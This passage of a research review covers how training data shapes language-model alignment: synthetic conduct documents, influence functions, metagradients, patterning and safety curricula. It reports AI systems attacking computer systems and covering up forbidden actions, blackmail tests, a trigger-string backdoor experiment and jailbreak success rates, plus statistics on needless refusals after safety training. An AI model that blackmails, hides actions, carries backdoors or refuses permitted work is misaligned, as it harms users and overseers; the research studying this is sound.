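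On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on good conduct and the one trained on bad conduct mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the average differences among the three were not significant.

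Bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour than good ones. Korbak and colleagues suggest that both sets made the topic of alignment more prominent, which may have helped later training. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues compared their documents with no documents at all, so some of the improvement they found might have come from training on any text about AI conduct. A set of stories about badly behaved AIs would be a useful control.

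The two companies' findings partly agree. OpenAI's models also took a blackmail test, in which the version trained on good conduct did better than the one trained on bad conduct, and both did substantially better than the version without extra documents. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, since both companies used more than 300 million tokens. The inclusion of reasons probably doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's documents also gave each AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

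Other differences might matter more. Anthropic's documents described one named character and its principles in detail, while OpenAI's described invented AIs in particular scenarios. After the documents, Anthropic used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding. The timing of the documents could also matter. Because the two companies' methods differed in all these ways at once, their results don't show which difference was responsible.

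### How far does any of this reach?

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful than Kutasov and colleagues had been in May. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

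Kutasov and colleagues had found signs of the same problem. After training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks, so they had partly learned about a character called Claude. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can show no misconduct on the blackmail tests and still generalise poorly elsewhere, because the tests cover only a few kinds of situation.

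Results were more encouraging in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where AI agents devised training methods and data for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

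Chen and colleagues tackled one failure at a time, each already measurable with public tests. Training against deception can carry over to new kinds of deception without producing a generally trustworthy model. Lindsey's statement is about the broader aim of shaping a whole character, where a developer can't list every situation that matters. The evidence so far suggests that training will transfer somewhat between forms of a known problem, and much less between different problems.

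### Choosing the content

Anthropic, for example, has described how it varies its own data. To write documents about the constitution, Claude first lists about a hundred types of text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divides these into several thousand narrower types, writes several documents for each, and revises them in a separate step. Anthropic instructs Claude to write critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones, and not to invent facts about the constitution or use overused names such as Chen and Sarah.

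Variety helped both in LIMA's fine-tuning and in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the irrelevant tools made the tasks more varied. Variety shrinks the version space, the set of rules that fit the data, by breaking accidental correlations. If every example of good conduct is a chat without tools, the rule "behave well in chats without tools" fits the data perfectly. Varying features that no plausible rule depends on would add work without excluding any of these rules.

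There is less direct evidence from values training for contrast cases, which separated the four refusal rules. The clearest demonstration in a language model comes from an experiment that taught harmful behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a particular string of characters, and 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden condition a *backdoor*. The contrast between the two halves of the data taught the model when to misbehave, even outside coding.

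A developer can use the same kind of contrast to teach a model when to refuse, as long as the training data and the tests both include harmful and harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, a large open model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A developer who measured only the first rate could raise it by training the model to refuse everything.

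Of these choices, context has the best experimental support, because the educational control and inoculation prompting change the context while keeping the responses fixed. Training on responses that include reasons has produced large effects, but no experiment has yet separated the effect of the reasons from that of the response's general quality. A developer writing alignment data could therefore start by checking what each response would suggest about the assistant to someone who saw only the conversation around it. The developer can then use varied situations and contrast cases to exclude the unintended rules this check reveals, and use tests unlike the training data to see whether others remain.

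## Can the right training data be calculated from the wanted result?

In most experiments on language models so far, researchers guessed which examples would teach the wanted behaviour, trained on them and checked the result. Solving the teacher's optimisation problem would mean working backwards, by fixing the result and computing the data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, because each candidate dataset would need its own training run and there are far too many to try.

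The usual first step is to give each training example a weight instead of simply including or excluding it. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The finished model's loss on some target examples then depends smoothly on the weights, at least in principle, so a developer can use the gradient to find small weight changes that would lower the loss. Following the gradient leads to a better dataset, though not necessarily the best one. The gradient depends on every step of training, and the methods below differ mainly in how much of the training run they take into account.

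### Removing one example without retraining

An influence function looks only at the end of training. It estimates how the model would change if the developer removed one example and trained again. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example $z$ on a test case $z'$ as

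$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, which measures how that loss changes with the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the gradient into a shift of the weights. The gradient for $z'$ converts that shift into a change in the loss on $z'$. A positive score means that removing $z$ would make the model worse on $z'$.

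Suppose a model has one weight, which settles at the average of its training labels. With nine examples labelled 0 and one labelled 10, the weight is 1. The method predicts that removing the 10 would lower the weight to 0.1, but the true value is 0. With five examples of each label, the weight is 5, and the method predicts a drop of 0.5 for each 10 removed. Five such drops would lower the weight to 2.5, but removing all five 10s actually lowers it to 0. Each estimate is calculated with the other examples still in place, so adding the estimates together gives the wrong result for a group.

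Applying the formula to neural networks introduces further errors. The formula requires weights at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train that far, and a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. $H$ would also have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores still find the right examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned a particular fact. They took test cases that only the model with those sentences got right, and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", the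 best figure was 30%, while a simple word-matching search scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. An influence score is therefore reasonable evidence that an example is related to a behaviour, but weak evidence that it teaches the behaviour.

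In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on behaviour closer to alignment. They scored fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on a model's safety refusals, changed a small share of them, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Change to the selected examples | Score on a set of harmful requests | Score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals |
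|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Double the weight of those predicted to help | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| Delete those predicted to harm | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| Give those predicted to help new, safe responses | 88.0% | 25.2% |
| Give random examples new, safe responses | 79.5% | 50.4% |

The second and third rows reweight the existing responses, which is the kind of change the influence function makes predictions about, and neither improved safety. Rewriting the responses did, and it worked much better on the selected examples than on random ones. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast in four models when they taught them to admit that a question has no known answer. The scores identified prompts where a new response would have a large effect, even though they mispredicted the effect of reweighting the old responses. This favours a teacher who can write new responses over one who can only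 select from a pool. However, the safer model also refused far more harmless requests, as the last column shows.

### Matching gradients

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, avoid $H$ by looking at individual training steps. A gradient step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on a target example $z'$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z')\cdot\nabla \ell(z).$$

An example therefore helps when its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. LESS adds up this agreement over several checkpoints, replacing plain gradients with the steps the Adam optimiser would take. It compares only the directions of the two vectors because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

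The calculation is circular, because it chooses the training data using checkpoints that themselves depend on the training data. Xia and colleagues avoid this by first training on a random 5% of the pool. They use the four checkpoints from that run to score all 270,000 examples, then train a fresh model on the highest-scoring 5%.

| Mistral-7B trained on | General knowledge | Questions in nine languages | Reasoning |
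|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| A random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| The 5% that LESS selected | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |

With an older model, Llama-2-7B, training on the whole pool still gave better results on two of the three tests. However, LESS seems to detect more than shared vocabulary. For a Bengali question about a passage, word matching retrieved other Bengali texts, while LESS selected an English example that also required answering from a passage.

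Its main error, as in the averaging example, is that it scores each example alone and adds up the effects. A duplicate of a high-scoring example gets the same score, although it may add little. In the refusal problem with four possible rules, the developer needed both contrast cases, but this kind of ranking could put fifty copies of one above the other. Loss is also an imperfect target, since a lower loss on the target responses doesn't always mean the model writes better responses.

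### Looking further ahead

The greedy teacher in Lessard and colleagues' experiments chose each example for its immediate benefit and could take far longer than necessary. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, apply the same correction to pretraining, using Pontryagin's principle. They give each document one fixed weight for the whole run and try to minimise the target loss summed over all training steps. Document $x_n$ gets the score

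$$\sum_t \lambda_{t+1}\cdot\nabla \ell(x_n,\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$. LESS compares a document's gradient with the target's gradient at that moment. The vector $\lambda_{t+1}$ instead records how a small change in the weights after that step would affect the target loss from then on. To compute it, Gu and colleagues run training forwards, then work back from the last step to the first.

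Doing this for a full pretraining run would take far too much computation, so they used a model with 160 million parameters, a sample of 160,000 documents and training runs of only 100 steps, starting from five different checkpoints. They then trained a second small model to predict the scores from the text and used it to select 40% of a corpus of 125 billion tokens. The target was LIMA, the set of about a thousand good answers that Zhou and colleagues had used for fine-tuning.

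A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 51.0% on nine tests after training on the selected text, compared with 49.3% for random text and 49.0% for text chosen by influence functions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters needed about half the usual computation to reach the same accuracy. Selecting the data took about a ninth as much computation as training that larger model, and a developer can reuse the selection.

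Most of the error probably comes from the substitutions. The second small model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.52 with the calculated scores. Looking further ahead also helped less than the theory might suggest. On a small model, the full method scored 45.0%, a version that looked one step ahead scored 44.6%, and ordinary training scored 43.2%. Applying Pontryagin's principle literally in each round would put all the weight on a single document, so the method moves the weights only part of the way there.

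In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute the exact slope through a whole training run. They call this slope a *metagradient*. The calculation needs every intermediate state of the model in reverse order. Storing all of them would take too much memory, so they save a few and rerun parts of the training to recover the others.

Even when computed exactly, the metagradients were often infinite or useless with ordinary training, because the result changed too abruptly as the data changed. Engstrom and colleagues had to make training respond more smoothly, in one case by using a wider network and scaling down its outputs. Their method then adds or removes copies of examples according to the metagradient, trains again and repeats. A small model trained on their selection from LESS's pool scored 36.7% on reasoning, against 35.2% with either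 LESS's selection or the whole pool. They also saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because the method adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) extend the method to preference pairs in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained reward models, which score responses, on about 155,000 comparisons by users of a public website. The target was a smaller set of comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, made by qualified people or by automatic checks. Their weights brought the loss on unseen target comparisons to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of the older methods, which score and filter individual examples. When the older methods kept only a small share of the pairs, they favoured those in which the longer response had won, which could teach a reward model to judge by length.

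Driss and colleagues got much worse results when they looked only a step or so ahead, as the greedy teacher's failures would suggest. The approach is more practical because weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, and because the target can be something that is hard to train on directly. For example, training a reward model directly to rank chatbots correctly gave a correlation of 0.325 with the true ranking, while ordinary training on data weighted for that purpose gave 0.625.

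Some researchers apply similar calculations to safety. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a method that selects medical training data using a safety target validated by clinicians. The weights on the training examples can concentrate on a few of them and make the ranking of the rest unreliable, so the method includes a term that spreads the weights out. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) instead describes selecting a single safety example and training an already fine-tuned model on it for ten passes.

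### Aiming at a model's internal structure

All these methods judge a dataset by the finished model's outputs on some target, so they can't be used to choose between two rules that give the same outputs there. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, aim at the model's internal structure instead. They describe this as the reverse of interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network operates.

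The basic quantity is the *susceptibility*, which is how much an internal measure responds to a small change in the mix of training data. One such measure is the average rise in loss when the weights of one attention head vary around their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Wang and Murfet can estimate the response without retraining. They add noise to gradient descent to sample many settings of the weights near the trained ones. For each setting they record the internal measure $\phi$, the loss $\ell$ on a particular token in its context, and the average loss $L$. The susceptibility is

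$$\chi = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell - L).$$

Giving the token more weight in training makes settings with a high loss on it less likely. If $\phi$ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

Repeating this for many measures and many tokens fills a matrix $\chi$, with one row per measure and one column per token. For a small change $dh$ in the data mix, the measures change by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. To find the data for a wanted change, they invert the relationship:

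$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{wanted}}.$$

The pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted result, or comes as close as possible. Suppose one extra unit of fiction raises measure A by 2 and measure B by 1, and one extra unit of news raises B by 1 and leaves A unchanged. To raise A by 2 and keep B the same, the developer adds one unit of fiction and removes one of news.

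Some targets cannot be reached. If fiction and news both raised A exactly twice as much as B, no mix of the two could raise A and lower B. For a target of raising A by 1 and lowering B by 2, the formula would give no change, because that target is perpendicular to every response the data can produce. Other targets can be reached only in theory. If a measure barely responds to any data, the formula gives an enormous change, but the relationship holds only for small changes.

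### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

The first experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Such models develop an *induction circuit*, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the".

Earlier research found that one pattern in the susceptibility matrix links this circuit to tokens in repeated sequences. When the target matches such a pattern, the inversion is simple and amounts to reweighting the tokens on the data side of the pattern. Wang and Murfet gave the tokens with the strongest link a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weight.

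With a weight of 0, the circuit hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed sooner and became stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Every change to the weight made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing the circuit also affected how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

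The result shows that the measurements identify tokens that matter to the circuit. The test is fairly easy, because anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing repeated sequences would prevent it from forming. The calculation also took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment is closer to the problem of choosing a model's values. A network had to learn to tell whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so the network could fit all the data either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The missing sequences are contrast cases, and a network's accuracy on them shows which rule it learned. Accuracy is close to 1 if the network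 checks nesting and close to 0 if it only counts.

Wang and Murfet tried to change which rule networks learn without adding any contrast cases. This could not work on a version-space learner, but a network is more likely to learn some rules that fit the data than others, and their method is meant to change which ones.

They measured each rule's complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which describes how precisely the weights must be set for the rule to work. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The range of weights that keeps the loss below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near the bottom, the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

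In Bayesian theory, when two rules fit $n$ examples equally well, the learner favors the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly $n$ raised to the difference between the two coefficients. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the factor is about 450. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent favors rules in a similar way, which has some support but has not been proven.

They used networks that had already learned one rule or the other, and estimated how 1,024 training sequences affected the complexity of each rule. Two kinds of sequence stood out, both of which are rejected by both rules. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))", and were predicted to make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one type than the other and usually go wrong early, as in "))()".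 They were predicted to make the counting rule more complex.

For each kind, they replaced part of the training data with newly generated sequences and trained 100 networks.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the contrast cases |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. A teacher who wanted networks to learn nesting might well have added these near misses and would have got the opposite result. With the "almost equal" sequences, more networks learned nesting, but not reliably.

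When Wang and Murfet checked the complexities, they found that the first dataset had made nesting more complex and hardly changed counting, as predicted. They expected the second to make counting more complex, but both rules became simpler, nesting by much more. The second dataset still moved the networks in the intended direction, but for a different reason than the one it was designed around. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a theory of small changes, which is plausible because they had removed about a third of the original examples. On another task, the same error could push a model towards the wrong rule.

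### What it would take to choose a model's values

The bracket experiment started with networks that had learned each rule, and the researchers identified these networks using contrast cases. To do the same for honesty, a developer would need one model that is always honest, another that is honest only when it expects to be checked, and a reliable way to tell them apart. With all that, the developer could simply keep the honest model. The calculation would be more useful if it worked on small models and carried over to large ones. Driss and colleagues' weights did carry over, though the task was judging answers to technical questions. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in a model of 14 million parameters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

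Someone would also have to express the value as an internal measure. Wang and Murfet's example is a requirement that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. That target seems wrong for honesty, because a model has to recognise deception to warn a user about a scam. A better target would separate recognising deception from practising it. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between their measures and safe behaviour needs more study.

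They also suggest making an unwanted rule more complex. An agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner might learn to go to the corner, and the right data could make that rule harder to represent. But a developer who knows about both rules can move the cheese. Patterning would be most valuable when a developer can describe the unwanted rule but can't produce or label the cases that would expose it, such as deception too subtle for human reviewers to notice.

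Methods that aim at outputs are much closer to practical use, but they depend on the target examples. Kutasov and colleagues saw test scores improve without a matching improvement in separate audits. An algorithm could produce the same mismatch more efficiently if the target examples resemble the final tests too closely. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests that differ from the target examples and never using them to select data.

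The compute required may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. Wang and Murfet expect their measurements to take relatively less compute as models grow, and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, much as Gu and colleagues did with their scores. If measuring took less compute, a developer could also make many small changes during training and measure again after each one, instead of making one large change. Wang and Murfet plan to develop this version but have not yet tested it.

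## Does the order of alignment data matter in language models?

Influence scores and metagradients help a developer decide how much weight to give each example, but not when to use it in training. A developer can change the order of examples within a training stage, the order of the stages, or the point in pretraining when examples of good and bad conduct are introduced. Experiments on these three choices have given quite different results.

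### Easy pairs before hard ones

DPO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a fixed earlier copy called the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt with a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The gap $r$ starts at zero and grows as the model learns to favour the better response. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta r)$, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect.

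Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) built a curriculum called Curri-DPO on this loss. A judge such as GPT-4 ranked four responses to each prompt. The model first trained on the best response against the worst, then on the best against the third-best, and finally on the best against the second-best, where the difference in quality is smallest. The model trained in each stage became the reference model for the next. Within a stage, the order was random.

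Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, adapted the idea to harmful requests. To rank pairs from different prompts on one scale, they had the model answer each prompt before any training, then used a small encoder to turn its answer and the pair's safe and unsafe responses into vectors. A pair's score is the answer's similarity to the safe response minus its similarity to the unsafe one. A pair with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.3 and counts as easy, while one with similarities of 0.4 and 0.7 scores −0.3 and counts as hard.

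Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard, splits them into three equal buckets, and trains on one bucket per stage. As in Curri-DPO, the reference model changes between stages. Each stage starts with the easiest pairs in its bucket and adds harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly. After a fraction $u$ of the stage, batches are drawn from roughly the easiest fraction $\sqrt{u}$ of the bucket, so half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage.

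Kumar and colleagues first had to clean their training data. In one of their two public datasets, 82% of the "preferred" responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer. After cleaning, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained. The researchers then trained three open models that other people had modified to remove their built-in refusals, and tested them on three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three sets and three training runs.

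| Method | Order of pairs | New reference models | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi-1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | random | no | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sequential | easy to hard | no | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Curri-DPO | easy bucket first, random within it | yes | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Growing pool | from an expanding set of easy pairs | no | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
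| Staged-Competence | growing pool within each bucket | yes | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence also made the models harder to trick into harmful answers. Five attack methods succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% after standard DPO. Needless refusals stayed close to zero on one test, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three points.

### How much of the gain comes from order?

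The sequential method differs from standard DPO only in the order of its training data, and it accounts for about 4 points of the 13.6-point gain. That figure is uncertain for Qwen3, where the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs of standard DPO. The rest of the gain comes from methods that change more than the order.

The growing pool changes how often each pair appears in training. Let $d$ be a pair's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If batches are drawn at random from the available pool, a pair appears about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair. In a run equivalent to five passes through the data, the easiest pairs appear about ten times each, while those in the hardest tenth appear about 0.5 times each on average, so the method leaves out many of them.

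The growing pool could help because it shows the hardest preference pairs less often, rather than because of the order. Some of those pairs may have wrong or confusing labels, like the mislabelled images that the best schedules never reached in Wu and colleagues' experiments. To test this, a developer could show each pair as often as the growing pool does, but in random order.

Changing the reference model also affects training directly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, as it was here, and $r$ has reached 30 for some pair. The factor $\sigma(-\beta r)$ has then fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. When the current model becomes the new reference, $r$ returns to zero and the factor to 0.5, so the gradient from similar pairs can be about ten times as large in the next stage. Kumar and colleagues saw the separation between safe and unsafe responses jump at each change of stage, and it ended about 2.5 times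 as large as after standard DPO.

The same reset would happen if the buckets held random pairs. Kumar and colleagues did not run that control or a hard-to-easy one, so the experiment shows that the full method works better than standard DPO, but not that difficulty order is the main reason. The five methods differed mainly on unfamiliar requests. On test pairs similar to the training data, they were all within about three points of one another.

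### Training on other tasks after safety training

Companies often fine-tune safety-trained models for their own purposes. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) report that Ung and colleagues (2024) found that safety suffers more when task training comes after safety training than when it comes first. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extended this work to three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They fine-tuned two models on the tasks in all six possible orders, using 5,000 examples of each task.

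Before this training, Mistral-7B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B with 5.8%. The table shows the rates afterwards.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |
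| Code, summaries, questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |

Every order made both models less safe, and the orders that ended with science questions were the worst. Most of these figures come from a single run. The last order in the table had three runs per model, and the results varied by only a few points, much less than the difference between the best and worst orders.

The content of the last task may matter as well as its position. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on different fifths of a harmless instruction dataset. Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the fifth with the largest gradients, and 5.8% after training on a fifth with middling gradients. The examples with large gradients tended to ask for short answers where the model would normally write longer ones. Science questions might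 do more damage for this reason, but the six-order experiment did not test this.

### Mixing safety examples into every stage

*Replay* means repeating examples from earlier training, or similar ones, while the model learns something new. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to the data for each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests worded to look suspicious with helpful answers.

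They compared two ways of using these examples. One trained the model to imitate the given responses, as in SFT. The other, *distillation*, trained it to keep the original model's next-token scores on the examples. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. "Needless refusals" are refusals of difficult but harmless requests.

| Added to task training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: needless refusals |
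|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no task training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Nothing | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Imitation | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitation almost eliminated harmful answers but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still tended to help with harmful requests and Llama still tended to refuse harmless ones. Neither method noticeably reduced how well the models learned the three tasks, so a developer who measured only task scores would have missed these differences.

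Replay also made the order of tasks matter much less. With both methods, Mistral's rate of harmful answers stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% across all six orders, compared with a range of 18 points under task training alone. Llama's range shrank from 32 points to about one. The rate of needless refusals still varied by 10 to 12 points between orders.

The mix of replay examples matters too. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in two training orders on Mistral, needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

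### Helpfulness first or harmlessness first

Developers also have to choose which alignment goal to train for first. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3 model on preference pairs for harmlessness, then on pairs for helpfulness. Their method tries to stop the second stage from undoing the first. It finds the directions in which the first stage changed the weights most and limits the second stage to other directions.

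Even with this protection, the model did better on whichever goal it was trained on last. With helpfulness last, it scored 88.1% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness. With harmlessness last, it scored 92.7% and 61.9%. The averages, 79.6% and 77.3%, are close enough that Lin and colleagues describe their method as robust to training order. But changing the order shifted the helpfulness score by more than nine points, which would matter to a developer who especially cared about helpfulness.

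The paper also gives 69.9% for the first helpfulness score, so small differences in these results mean little. The results also don't show how large the effect of order would be in ordinary DPO, where nothing protects the first goal.

### When a model meets bad examples

During pretraining, the developer can choose whether a model learns related skills together or one after the other. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this with small two-layer networks. For each sequence, the network had to work out from four examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string.

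In the balanced curriculum, each of the two tasks made up half of the training sequences. In the imbalanced curriculum, one task made up 90% of the sequences at first, and the mix gradually became equal. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one did.

Bruijns and colleagues then took the networks that had learned both tasks and trained them to refuse one. The balanced networks also refused the other task for a while, seemingly because they used the same internal parts for both tasks. The imbalanced networks hardly did. Disabling the second attention layer in the balanced networks reduced accuracy to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, the same change reduced accuracy on the first symbol to 2% and left accuracy on the last at 99%.

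The mix doesn't have to change over time for this to happen. Five networks trained on a constant 85:15 mix also learned both tasks and showed little unwanted refusal. Learning one task before the other seems to matter more than the schedule that causes it.

A second experiment was closer to alignment. Bruijns and colleagues created an artificial language in which each sentence gives a person's name, job, city and so on. Five rules restrict the combinations, including one that requires anyone called Alice to be a builder. They pretrained four-layer networks on a mixture of sentences that followed the rules and sentences that broke them, then fine-tuned the networks only on sentences that followed all five.

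In the balanced curriculum, 40% of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the imbalanced curriculum, the share rose from 5% to 80%, giving the same total. After fine-tuning, each network generated 500 sentences, and hardly any broke a rule with either curriculum.

They also tested the rules directly. They gave the networks 250 unfinished sentences, such as one that named Alice and stopped just before her job, and measured the probability of a completion that would break the rule. The balanced networks gave these completions a clearly higher probability than the imbalanced ones. The difference also appeared with up to 40 rules and in networks with one, four or eight layers.

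### Why free writing can hide the difference

When a fine-tuned network generates text freely, it is likely to produce sentences like those it was just trained on. Its sentences about Alice may also leave out her job, in which case they can't break the rule. The direct test gives the network openings that did not appear in training and that set up situations where the rule applies.

Suppose only 2% of a network's free sentences reach an unfamiliar case of this kind, and the network breaks the rule in half of them. Then only 1% of its free sentences break the rule this way, but the failure rate in a direct test is 50%. An evaluation that samples ordinary chatbot conversations could similarly miss a problem that appears only in rare situations.

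### Do the last data simply count most?

Much of this evidence fits the simple explanation that later training overwrites earlier training. Lin and colleagues' model did better on the goal it was trained on last, and safety declined when training on other tasks followed safety training. In the artificial language, the share of free sentences that broke a rule closely tracked the share of such sentences in the current training data.

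The six-order experiment only partly fits. Training Llama on code first raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.8% to 30.4%. When code came last, the rate fell slightly in one order and by 14 points in the other, as if training on code moved the model towards a middling level of safety whether it started above or below that level. Science questions, by contrast, raised the rate by about 5 points when they came first and by 13 or 22 points when they came last, so their effect depended on what the model had learned before.

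Bruijns and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by reversing their imbalanced curriculum, so that the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5%. If the last data counted most, these networks should have followed the rules better than networks trained on most of the rule-breaking sentences late. They did at the end of pretraining, but after identical fine-tuning they did worse on the direct test.

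The reversed networks ended up about as bad as networks pretrained on data with 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. The networks that started with clean data saw eight times as many rule-breaking sentences as networks trained with 5% throughout, but did about as well. A developer who compared the curricula before fine-tuning would have chosen the one that did worse afterward.

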